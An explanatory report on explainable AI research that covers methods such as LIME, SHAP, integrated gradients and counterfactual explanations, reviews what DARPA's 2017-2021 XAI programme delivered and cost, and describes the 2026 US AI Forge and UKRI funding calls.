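# Explainable AI research: what it has achieved and how it is funded

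## What is explainable AI research meant to achieve?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on how to make the outputs, behaviour or workings of AI systems understandable to people. It includes both methods that produce explanations and the design of models that people can follow without a separate explanation. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021, and public funders were still opening new calls for such research in 2026.

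Researchers do not agree on an exact definition of explainable AI (XAI). Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, calls the concept "rather ill-defined" and adopts a definition in which XAI makes both the internal logic of an algorithm and its outcome accessible to people. Explaining one does not necessarily explain the other. A loan applicant can learn why a bank's model turned her down without learning how the model works, while an engineer who knows a good deal about the model's internals may have nothing useful to tell her.

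The case for explainable AI research is clearest in medicine. Stefanowski gives several reasons why a hospital might want explanations. Physicians need to check the clinical logic behind an output before a high-risk treatment. Explanations can also expose biased data or false correlations. And because physicians carry the legal responsibility, they need evidence to justify what they did. He also hopes that an explainable model might help scientists find patterns nobody had noticed.

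### Why a neural network is a black box

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers. Developers can read every weight and still not know why the network gave a particular output, because individual weights do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

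Even a small neural network can be hard to explain. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. By their count, this toy model had 941 weights and 40 neurons, with complex interdependencies that made its internal state hard to convey. Larger networks can have millions of interacting variables.

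Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Their example of a secret model is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can require over 130 input variables, but it does not seem to be more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a couple of them.

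Researchers have responded to opacity in different ways. *Post hoc explanation* leaves the model unchanged and produces an account of its outputs after training. A model that is *interpretable by design* has a form that lets a person follow how it reaches an output, such as a short decision tree or a points score that a doctor can memorise. Rudin and colleagues describe training such a model as minimising prediction error plus a penalty for being hard to interpret, within constraints that suit the field. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal representations and computations. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. Both companies and universities work on mechanistic interpretability, and staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed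 to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues. *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 funding call from UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, makes similar distinctions. It lists post hoc "output reasoning", mechanistic interpretability and "imposed explainability" as separate areas of active research, along with the study of a system's intermediate steps and of its uncertainty.

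The need for post hoc explanation depends partly on how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the view that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. Rudin and colleagues reply that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off, and that an interpretable model often ends up more accurate because its developers can see what is wrong with it. Their case is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past strokes, where most algorithms perform about equally well. They accept that neural networks do better on images, sound and text. They argue that these networks can also be made interpretable without losing accuracy, but the evidence they cite comes from computer vision.

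Explanations can also be *local*, covering one output, or *global*, covering the model as a whole. A linear model multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. The coefficient is a global measure of how strongly the output depends on that feature. Multiplying it by one person's value for the feature gives a local measure of what the feature contributed to that person's score, as Chen, Covert and colleagues explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). A feature that matters a great deal overall can hardly matter in a given case. For example, missed payments may be the most important feature in a credit model but have no bearing on why it rejected somebody who never missed one.

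### Who wants an explanation, and for what

A common classification from Langer and colleagues divides the audiences for explanations into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts it. An explanation that satisfies one of these groups may be useless to another.

Developers mostly want explanations to help them find faults in their models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would score well in testing but fail in practice. A developer would struggle to spot this from the predictions, but a list of influential features would include the ID number.

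Users, the people who act on a system's output, need different explanations at different times. A doctor with a risk-assessment tool wants an overview of the system when she first gets it, and the reasons for a patient's score when she treats that patient. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives this example and describes interviews with 20 designers, which produced more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, across 16 applications. No single algorithm answers all these questions, and researchers built many existing algorithms mainly to help developers inspect their own models.

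People affected by a decision may never see the system. Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help such a person understand why the decision was reached, give her grounds to contest it, and show what she could change to get a different result next time. They argued in 2017 that European data protection law offered little support for these aims.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) says that regulators need documented evidence and audit trails. A table in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry that also draws on Langer and colleagues, lists fairness and informed consent as goals for both regulators and affected people, and trust as a goal for users and developers. Deployers, the organisations that put a system into operation, use explanations to keep it reliable and to justify its outputs to customers.

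*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality regulators and auditors need may conflict with the simplicity end users want and the trust managers hope to build. Trust is a particularly awkward goal because a bank's manager might like an explanation that reassures customers, while a customer with an error in her credit record needs one that gives her reason to complain. Rudin and colleagues say, more carefully, that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that the right decision may be not to.

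### LIME: a simple model around one case

Most well-known post hoc methods are local. Many are *feature attributions*, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one output.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is based on the idea that a simple function can approximate a complicated one near a given input. Suppose a model classifies documents by topic. LIME takes one document, makes many variants of it by deleting words at random, and runs the model on each variant. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of each word, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Because the procedure needs only the original model's inputs and outputs, it works on any model.

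Formally, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $x$ the case, and $G$ the set of simple models to choose from. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ matches $f$ near $x$. In the standard version it is the sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs, with each variant $z$ weighted by its closeness $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ for some distance $D$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity; for text it simply forbids more than $K$ words. The person running LIME has to choose $K$, the distance and the width $\sigma$ that decides what counts as "near", so two analysts can get different explanations of the same output.

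Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed, as the accuracy figure had not, that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

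"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also acknowledges two limits of the method. If the model curves sharply even close to the case being explained, no linear model will match it, although the size of the mismatch can be estimated and reported. LIME can also only explain a prediction in terms of the features chosen for the explanation. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of important patches cannot reveal.

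### Shapley values and SHAP

Linear models make the division of credit look easy because their features do not interact. In most other models the effect of one feature depends on the values of the rest, and somebody has to decide how to share out the joint effect. Game theory has a standard rule for this. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To find what one employee deserves, compare the profit with and without her for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. That average is her *Shapley value*:

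$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $S$ is a group that does not include player $i$, and $v(S)$ is what the group earns. If the players arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that those who arrive before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. For a machine-learning model, the players are the features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known.

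Take an invented model of loan risk with two features, income and missed payments. For one applicant it outputs 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.20 with income only, 0.30 with missed payments only and 0.60 with both. There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

- Income first: income raises the output from 0.10 to 0.20, a step of 0.10. Missed payments then raise it to 0.60, a step of 0.40.
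- Missed payments first: they raise the output from 0.10 to 0.30, a step of 0.20. Income then raises it to 0.60, a step of 0.30.

Income gets the average of 0.10 and 0.30, which is 0.20. Missed payments get the average of 0.40 and 0.20, which is 0.30. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.50.

SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on this rule, starts from the output expected when no features are known and explains how the features lead from there to the actual output. Their main result is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up a number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not meet these conditions, but Lundberg and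 Lee found a weighting of the variants that makes a LIME-style regression return Shapley values.

Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets grows quickly, from four with two features to over a billion with 30. SHAP software therefore mostly relies on approximations. Chen and colleagues counted 24 distinct algorithms for estimating Shapley explanations.

### What "unknown" means

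An ordinary model cannot run with a feature missing. To get the output "with income only", the software has to fill in a value for missed payments, and the theorem does not specify which value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the most popular choices: a fixed reference value (the *baseline*), values drawn from the whole dataset (*marginal*), and values drawn from cases that match on the known features (*conditional*).

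The invented loan model shows how much the choice between marginal and conditional fill-in can change the result. Suppose that one applicant in ten has a low income and one in four has missed payments, but five in eight low-income applicants have missed payments. The model outputs 0.60 for applicants with both problems, about 0.07 for low income alone, about 0.27 for missed payments alone and about 0.01 for neither. The applicant has both. Marginal fill-in calculates "income only" by averaging 0.60 and 0.07, weighted by how common missed payments are in the whole population, which gives 0.20. Conditional fill-in weights them by how common missed payments are among low-income applicants, which gives 0.40.

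| | Marginal fill-in | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| Output, neither feature known | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Output, income only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Output, missed payments only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Output, both known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Credit to income | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| Credit to missed payments | 0.30 | 0.225 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, and the credits still sum to 0.50. But the main reason for her score has changed from missed payments to income.

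With a fixed baseline, a feature's attribution can depend on how the data are encoded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender among its inputs and a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets an attribution of zero if the data encode male as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if they encode male as 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that the variety of fill-ins makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. They objected most strongly to conditional fill-in, which can give credit to features the model never uses. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional method still gave those seven non-zero attributions. An auditor checking whether a model used a forbidden feature could therefore wrongly conclude that it did. Marginal fill-in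 avoids this problem, but it requires running the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur in reality.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional fill-in depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a loan-default model on data from the lending site LendingClub and let hypothetical applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell far more when the rankings came from marginal fill-in, because those rankings identified features the model used. In another experiment, they took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional method recovered more of the true genes because it spread credit across correlated ones. The loan result concerns the model's predictions,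 not what a real bank would do, but the distinction is useful because an applicant needs to know about the model, while a biologist wants to know about the disease. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

### Saliency maps

For images, where the features are pixels, an approach that needs less computation uses the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculated the derivative of a class score, say for "dog", with respect to every pixel of one picture, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The size of the derivative shows how strongly a small change in that pixel would move the score. Displayed as an image, these sizes form a *saliency map*, in which bright areas tend to coincide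 with the object. As a global counterpart, they searched for an artificial image that maximises the score for a class, which shows what the network associates with dogs in general.

A gradient only describes what happens right next to the input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the map would show that $x$ is irrelevant, although $x$ is the only thing that produced the output. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

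$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, this gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

This approach therefore also needs a baseline, which for images is often a black picture. Two principled methods can still disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley rule splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

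### Counterfactual explanations

Attributions give an applicant numbers but no advice on what to change. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000." Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the idea for automated decisions, considered it an advantage that nobody has to examine or understand the system's internal workings.

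The method searches for a new input $x'$ that gives the desired output $y'$ and lies as close as possible to the real input $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The factor $\lambda$ increases until the output is near enough to the target. Almost everything else depends on the distance $d$. When Wachter and colleagues applied plain squared distance to their law-school network, and asked what would give each student an average predicted grade, the answers included a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. They then added up the absolute changes instead, each divided by the typical spread of that feature, which favours changing few features. This gave readable results, such as that one student would have needed an exam score of 34.0. For the two Black students in the sample, the answer was a different exam score *and* being white,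 which exposed the model's dependence on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction did not depend on race, because it describes only one of many possible ways to get a different outcome.

Because there are many possible counterfactuals, someone has to choose among them. Stefanowski lists properties that a good counterfactual should have, including that it changes the decision, alters few features, requires nothing impossible (such as becoming younger) and resembles cases that exist. Some of these properties conflict, and even very similar methods can return quite different advice. Images are harder, because the smallest change that flips a network's label is often barely visible to a person and explains nothing.

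### Three tests of progress

All of these methods produce something that looks like an explanation. Judging whether a method has achieved anything is easier if we separate three questions that papers in the field often treat as one.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers can test it without human participants, for example by checking how often a simple model that stands in for the original gives the same outputs. But Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti in which explainers missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weight. These results are a reason not to judge an explainer by high agreement between the two models' outputs.

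**Do people understand the model better?** An explanation can be faithful without helping people understand the model. A printout of all 941 weights of the law-school network would be perfectly faithful, but it would help nobody understand the network. Testing understanding requires a user study, an experiment that measures what people understand, decide or feel when given an explanation. In *forward simulation*, for example, participants use explanations to predict the model's outputs on new cases. Participants may like an explanation, or feel that they understand it, without understanding the model better.

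**Does an outcome improve?** The outcome might be a correct diagnosis, a repaired fault or a wrongful refusal overturned. When a system gives advice, the relevant measure is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations. That is an improvement only if the recommendations were good, and in a hospital the same effect could lead a doctor to follow bad advice with more confidence.

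## What did DARPA's explainable AI programme deliver?

DARPA's programme produced many user studies, a range of new explanation methods and a public software toolkit. It did not produce the head-to-head comparison of methods that DARPA had planned, or a theory that could predict which explanations would work. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* reviewed the results when the programme ended in 2021. Of its four authors, David Gunning created the programme and ran it until 2019, Matt Turek then took over, Eric Vorm led the evaluation, and Yunyan Wang supported DARPA as a contractor. They are frank about some of the failures, but they were judging their own work and give almost no figures for how much the explanations helped.

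### What DARPA asked for

DARPA spent a year surveying researchers before it published its call for proposals in August 2016. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of creating machine-learning techniques to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It excluded research that would mainly improve existing practice gradually.

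DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. The first was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to pursue from an algorithm that searches large amounts of images, video and other data. Such algorithms often raise false alarms. The second was an operator of an autonomous system, such as a drone, who has to decide which future missions it can handle. The programme's two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy, came from these cases. The goal in both was appropriate reliance, so an explanation that helped the analyst reject a false alarm would count as a success.

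In its call, DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was often the most accurate approach and the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, showed about a dozen kinds of model on a graph of accuracy against explainability. Gunning labelled the explainability scale "notional", so the graph illustrated the assumption but was not evidence for it. Rudin and colleagues later disputed that there is a general trade-off.

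DARPA decided to fund methods at different points along the supposed trade-off. It described three strategies:

- *Deep explanation* changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to generate explanations of the first.
- *Interpretable models* replace the network with something more structured, such as a short list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
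- *Model induction* fits a simpler model to the behaviour of an existing one. DARPA's example was LIME.

Every technical team had to build a user interface along with its model. DARPA expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with research on how people use computers, and Gunning told bidders that each team should include people from both fields.

### Teams and money

Work began in May 2017 with eleven technical teams. Five worked on data analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator. DARPA planned an 18-month phase in which the technical teams would demonstrate their systems on problems they chose themselves, followed by a 30-month phase of "comparative evaluations".

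The Department of Defense's budget books list the programme on a separate line. The table compares the 2018 and 2019 versions of DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*. US fiscal years run from October to September.

| Fiscal year | 2018 budget book | 2019 budget book |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.090 million | – |
| 2018 | $18.446 million | $17.446 million |
| 2019 | $22.000 million (request) | $18.830 million |
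| 2020 | – | $26.050 million (request) |

The most recent figures for 2017 to 2019 add up to $47.4 million. The 2020 request would bring the total to $73.4 million, but requests are a poor guide to what a programme receives. DARPA requested $22 million for 2019, and a year later the figure for 2019 was 14% lower. Neither book has a figure for fiscal 2021, the programme's last year, so they do not provide a reliable total.

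Gunning told bidders he expected each technical team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. Eleven teams would therefore cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year, before any payment to the psychology team. The budget lines for 2017 to 2019 all fall within that range.

All of this money came from the budget for applied research, which the Pentagon defines as study to work out how to meet a specific need. Building systems for field tests is a separate category. It is therefore fair to judge the programme against what DARPA had promised: better methods, evidence that they helped users, a predictive theory of explanation and reusable software. The fact that no military unit was using its prototypes by 2021 does not by itself make the programme a failure.

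The programme also led to further spending. In its 2018 budget book, DARPA described another programme, Assured Autonomy, as an outgrowth of XAI. Assured Autonomy looked for ways to guarantee the safety of autonomous systems that learn. Its budget line for 2019 was $17.5 million, almost as large as XAI's.

### How the programme tested explanations

DARPA insisted from the start that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. Gunning's slides listed what those experiments should measure:

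- *Satisfaction*: how clear and useful users rate the explanation.
- *Mental model*: whether users understand individual decisions and the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do.
- *Task performance*: whether users make better decisions.
- *Trust*: whether users rely on the system when they should.
- *Correctability*: whether users can find and correct its errors. This earned a team "extra credit".

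The list covers understanding and outcomes well, but no item directly measures faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's computation. Users could still give high satisfaction ratings to a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Such an explanation would be more likely to fail when users had to predict the system's behaviour on new cases, so the value of a result depended on which measure a team used.

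*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha's mid-programme account, describes four experimental conditions. Participants would do a task using the new system with its explanations, the new system with partial explanations, the new system without explanations, or a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself.

An invented example shows why both comparisons without explanations are necessary. Suppose analysts judge 70% of recommendations correctly with the state-of-the-art system, 62% with the new system when it gives no explanations and 72% when it does. The explanations add ten percentage points, but the analysts gain only two points overall because the new system without explanations is eight points worse than the one it would replace. A study that only switched the explanations on and off would report the ten-point gain and miss the eight-point loss.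 The partial-explanation condition could then show which elements of the explanation produced the benefit.

The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018, and two more followed in the second phase. By the end, about 12,700 people had taken part in user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through it on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

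These numbers are large, but they measure effort. Gunning and colleagues do not say how many of the studies found that explanations improved understanding or decisions, or by how much. Nor do they say how many participants were intelligence analysts or military operators. Studies of online workers can show whether an explanation makes sense to a member of the public, but they are weaker evidence about an analyst who knows her subject and uses the same tool every day under pressure.

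For the programme's final year, Vorm's team at the Naval Research Laboratory developed an Explanation Scoring System, which scored the design of user studies rather than the quality of explanations. It covered the choice of task, participants, hypothesis, explanations and interface, and the methods for collecting and analysing data. A careful experiment could in principle get a high score even if it found no benefit from explanations. The scores were a useful check on the quality of the evidence, but they could not show which explanation method worked best.

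### Plans that changed

DARPA had intended to find out which methods worked best by giving the teams the same problems. Under the 2016 call, the evaluator would define common test problems in the first phase, and developers would test their systems on them in the second. In his slides, Gunning advised bidders to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project" and to think of problems that could grow into an open international competition.

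DARPA gradually dropped its plan for common test problems. In its February 2018 budget book, it still intended to define "common test problems" during fiscal 2019. In the March 2019 book, it planned only to define "test problems", although it still expected the government to select the ones for 2020. Gunning and colleagues explain that the programme gave up common problems because it "quickly became clear" that exploring many approaches across many fields would be more valuable.

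There were good reasons for this change. A method for explaining how a drone chooses its route may be of little use to an analyst sorting video clips, and a single test could have pushed all the teams towards whatever it happened to reward. But the change made the teams' results much harder to compare. If one team reports a gain with a robot and another with image questions, any difference between the gains might come from the method, the task, the participants or the underlying model. The programme could still show that an explanation helped in a particular setting, but it had lost its best way of showing that one kind of explanation was better than another.

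The psychology team's main task also changed. DARPA wanted a *computational model* of explanation, software that would predict how effective an explanation would be. Under Gunning's schedule, the team was to deliver the model after 24 months and then check its predictions against the technical teams' results. Such a model could have saved developers a great deal of work by letting them screen out weak explanations before recruiting anyone for a study. In March 2019, DARPA still planned to show in fiscal 2020 that the model's predictions were improving. Two years later, Gunning and colleagues called the model "a bridge too far".

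The IHMC team instead produced *descriptive* models of the steps by which an explanation might help a user. The user receives a recommendation with an explanation, forms a mental model of the system, and uses that mental model to do the task and to judge when to trust the system. Researchers can take a measurement at each step, which helps them find where an explanation fails. The evaluators used this structure to plan their studies. But developers cannot use a descriptive model to predict which of two explanations will work better.

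Gunning and colleagues do not say why the computational model failed. The loss of common problems probably made the task harder, because a predictive model needs comparable results to learn from and be tested against.

### What the teams built

The team at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on both problem areas. Gunning and Aha describe plans to test its systems on driving (using recorded journeys and a simulator), the strategy game StarCraft II, and questions about images. The team distinguished between *reflexive* explanations, which a system generates without a model of the user, and *rational* explanations, which it selects using a model of what the user already believes. For example, a reflexive explanation of why a car stopped might list everything that influenced the decision, while a rational one might mention only the cyclist the passenger had not seen.

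Berkeley researchers also studied *advisable* systems, which can take advice from a user as well as give explanations. A passenger might, for instance, tell a car to slow down near schools. The researchers found that the ability to take advice increased users' trust beyond what explanations achieved. Gunning and colleagues single out this result in their review, calling it "intriguing", and expect systems that both give and accept explanations to be important for close collaboration between people and AI.

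They do not report the effect size or the number of participants. Most importantly, the finding does not show why people trust the system more. They may trust it because they can correct it, which would be sensible if their corrections work. Or they may trust it because they feel in control, even when it ignores good advice or follows bad advice. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to include cases where the system is wrong and count how often users notice.

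Charles River Analytics, working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, took a more experimental approach. Its method, CAMEL, looks for how a model represents concepts that a user would recognise, then systematically includes or removes each concept and records how the output changes. It uses the results to build a causal model, which it turns into a narrative for the user. For example, if a network labels a scene as "loading a truck", and removing the crates changes the label but removing the driver does not, the narrative can identify the crates, but not the driver, as a cause of the label. This gives the explanation a firmer basis than plausibility alone, although it still depends on choosing the right concepts to test. The company applied the method to networks that classify data and to networks that learn by trial and error.

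Other projects included a tool for visualising deliberately corrupted training data, a robot that navigated indoors, and an image classifier that learned from a single example after a person pointed out the important features. This variety supports the claim that the programme widened the range of available techniques, but it would also have made them difficult to rank.

### Can explainability improve performance?

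The programme began with the assumption that making a model explainable tends to reduce its accuracy. When it ended, Gunning and colleagues reported "evidence that explainability can improve performance", meaning the model's performance on its own task, not the performance of a person using it.

They reason that learning to produce explanations gives a model more to learn from. Suppose a network learns to name birds from photographs. If the photographs are labelled only with the species, it may learn to recognise a seagull by the sea behind it. If it also has to describe the beak and feathers, training encourages it to use features of the bird itself. This could make its predictions more accurate, especially for seagulls photographed away from the sea.

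This is plausible, but it does not show that explanation itself causes the improvement. The network in the example also received extra information in the form of written descriptions. A fair test would compare it with a network that receives the same information but does not have to produce explanations. Gunning and colleagues include neither such a comparison nor accuracy figures in their review. They accept that the benefit may not appear in all cases and that "significant work remains" to establish when it does.

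The argument also applies only to systems that learn to explain during training. Post hoc methods such as LIME can make a model's predictions more accurate only if a developer uses the explanation to find and fix a fault. A few solid examples of improvement would be enough to refute DARPA's 2016 claim that the tension between accuracy and explainability is "inherent", but they would not show how often developers can expect to make a system explainable without losing accuracy.

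### The toolkit

DARPA delivered the software it had promised, though in a looser form. Its archived programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes a planned library of machine-learning and interface modules that others could use to build explainable systems. After further work, the modules could move into defence or commercial use. DARPA instead produced the XAI Toolkit, or XAITK, a public website that Gunning and colleagues describe as a collection of the programme's code, papers, reports and lessons learned. They hoped it would help anyone who has to check an AI system before relying on it.

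Publishing the toolkit made the research easier to reuse, but it is not evidence that anyone reused it. The Pentagon's operational test office published a short notice about the programme, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), the year after it ended. The notice shows that officials who test military equipment were interested in explainable AI, but not that they used the software. Evidence of use would be a record of a test in which they ran the software and found something they would otherwise have missed.

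## How do governments decide which explainability research to fund?

In 2026 the US and UK governments each started a programme to fund explainability research, based on a national AI strategy. The American agencies agreed with AI companies and defence officials on the problems they wanted solved, then invited universities to solve them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) let researchers choose the problems and asked applicants to review one another's proposals. Neither government had announced an award by early October 2026.

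### From one clause to AI Forge

The American programme began with a clause in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for a technology programme led by DARPA "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA's partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The clause named the topics and the agencies but did not specify which problems to fund.

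The agencies named the programme AI Forge and held a workshop in January 2026 to choose the research problems. Eight companies that develop frontier models attended, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's June 2026 report, *AI Forge*, does not mention universities among the attendees, although they will do the research. It says the participants reached a consensus on the research challenges. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan.

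According to NSF, the report sets out 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability, AI control (getting systems to reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks). The agencies plan to revisit the list every six months.

### What DARPA means by "operational interpretability"

DARPA wants researchers to move beyond explanations for routine settings to what it calls *operational interpretability*. The methods should work on large systems, suit each user's role and produce explanations that people can verify. They should help staff understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate its failures and oversee it. Researchers should also test the methods on benchmarks that resemble real missions.

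To see how the five interpretability challenges differ, suppose the army uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, to plan deliveries to a base. The agent works well for three weeks and then sends a convoy down a flooded road.

- *Causal interpretability.* Many current methods would only show which inputs went along with the decision. DARPA wants to know which mechanism inside the model caused it and how that mechanism will behave under stress. An engineer might find an internal representation of "shortest route", suppress it and check whether the agent now avoids the road. If it does, she has some basis for predicting what the agent will do in the next flood.
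- *Black-box analysis of long-running failures.* The army may have no access to the model's internals. Investigators would then have to work from records of what went into the agent and what came out. The cause could be a wrong map update in the first week or a gradual drift in behaviour. DARPA wants tools that monitor agents continuously and keep verifiable records, so that investigators can assign responsibility.
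- *Automated interpretability.* Experts cannot study every failure by hand. Software could write one explanation for the driver and another for the commander, but DARPA warns that automation may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. It therefore wants continuous verification of the explanations.
- *Interpretability of agents.* A perfect account of one output would not explain the route if the agent had set itself a bad intermediate goal, consulted a broken weather service and stored the wrong answer in its memory. Researchers would have to reconstruct the whole sequence. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, or tracing odd behaviour back to a particular part of the training.
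- *Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery.* The convoy is no help here, because this challenge concerns AI systems that do research. DARPA asks how anyone can check their results once they know more than the human experts. It wants evidence that other scientists can trace, audit and reproduce.

The last challenge is only loosely related to explainability. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without learning how an AI system found it, so a project could succeed here without making any system easier to understand.

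The other four address weaknesses in DARPA's first explainability programme, at least in principle. That programme's measures included no direct test of faithfulness, and DARPA gave up its plan for common test problems. The new report calls for both verification and benchmarks. However, the interpretability challenges include no specific benchmark or numerical target, so DARPA still has to decide what result would be good enough.

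### Choosing projects and paying for them

DARPA's programme page says that a nonprofit will administer the forum through which universities, companies and agencies take part, but does not name it. The programme's web portal, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, names Riverside Research as the organisation that handles submissions and contracts. In each funding cycle, a university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. Riverside Research passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council.

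Each university can submit only one abstract, so it makes the first selection. An interpretability group may have to convince university administrators that its proposal is better than a colleague's on cyberattacks before the council sees either.

AI Forge also promises university researchers access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which few of them could afford. In the first cycle, this support comes through cloud services, and applicants leave its cost out of their main budget. Its value for causal interpretability depends largely on whether teams can access model internals. A team that can only send prompts and read answers can investigate long-running failures, but it cannot suppress a mechanism inside the model. GovSignals tells applicants how to estimate their computing needs but doesn't specify whether they will get access to model internals.

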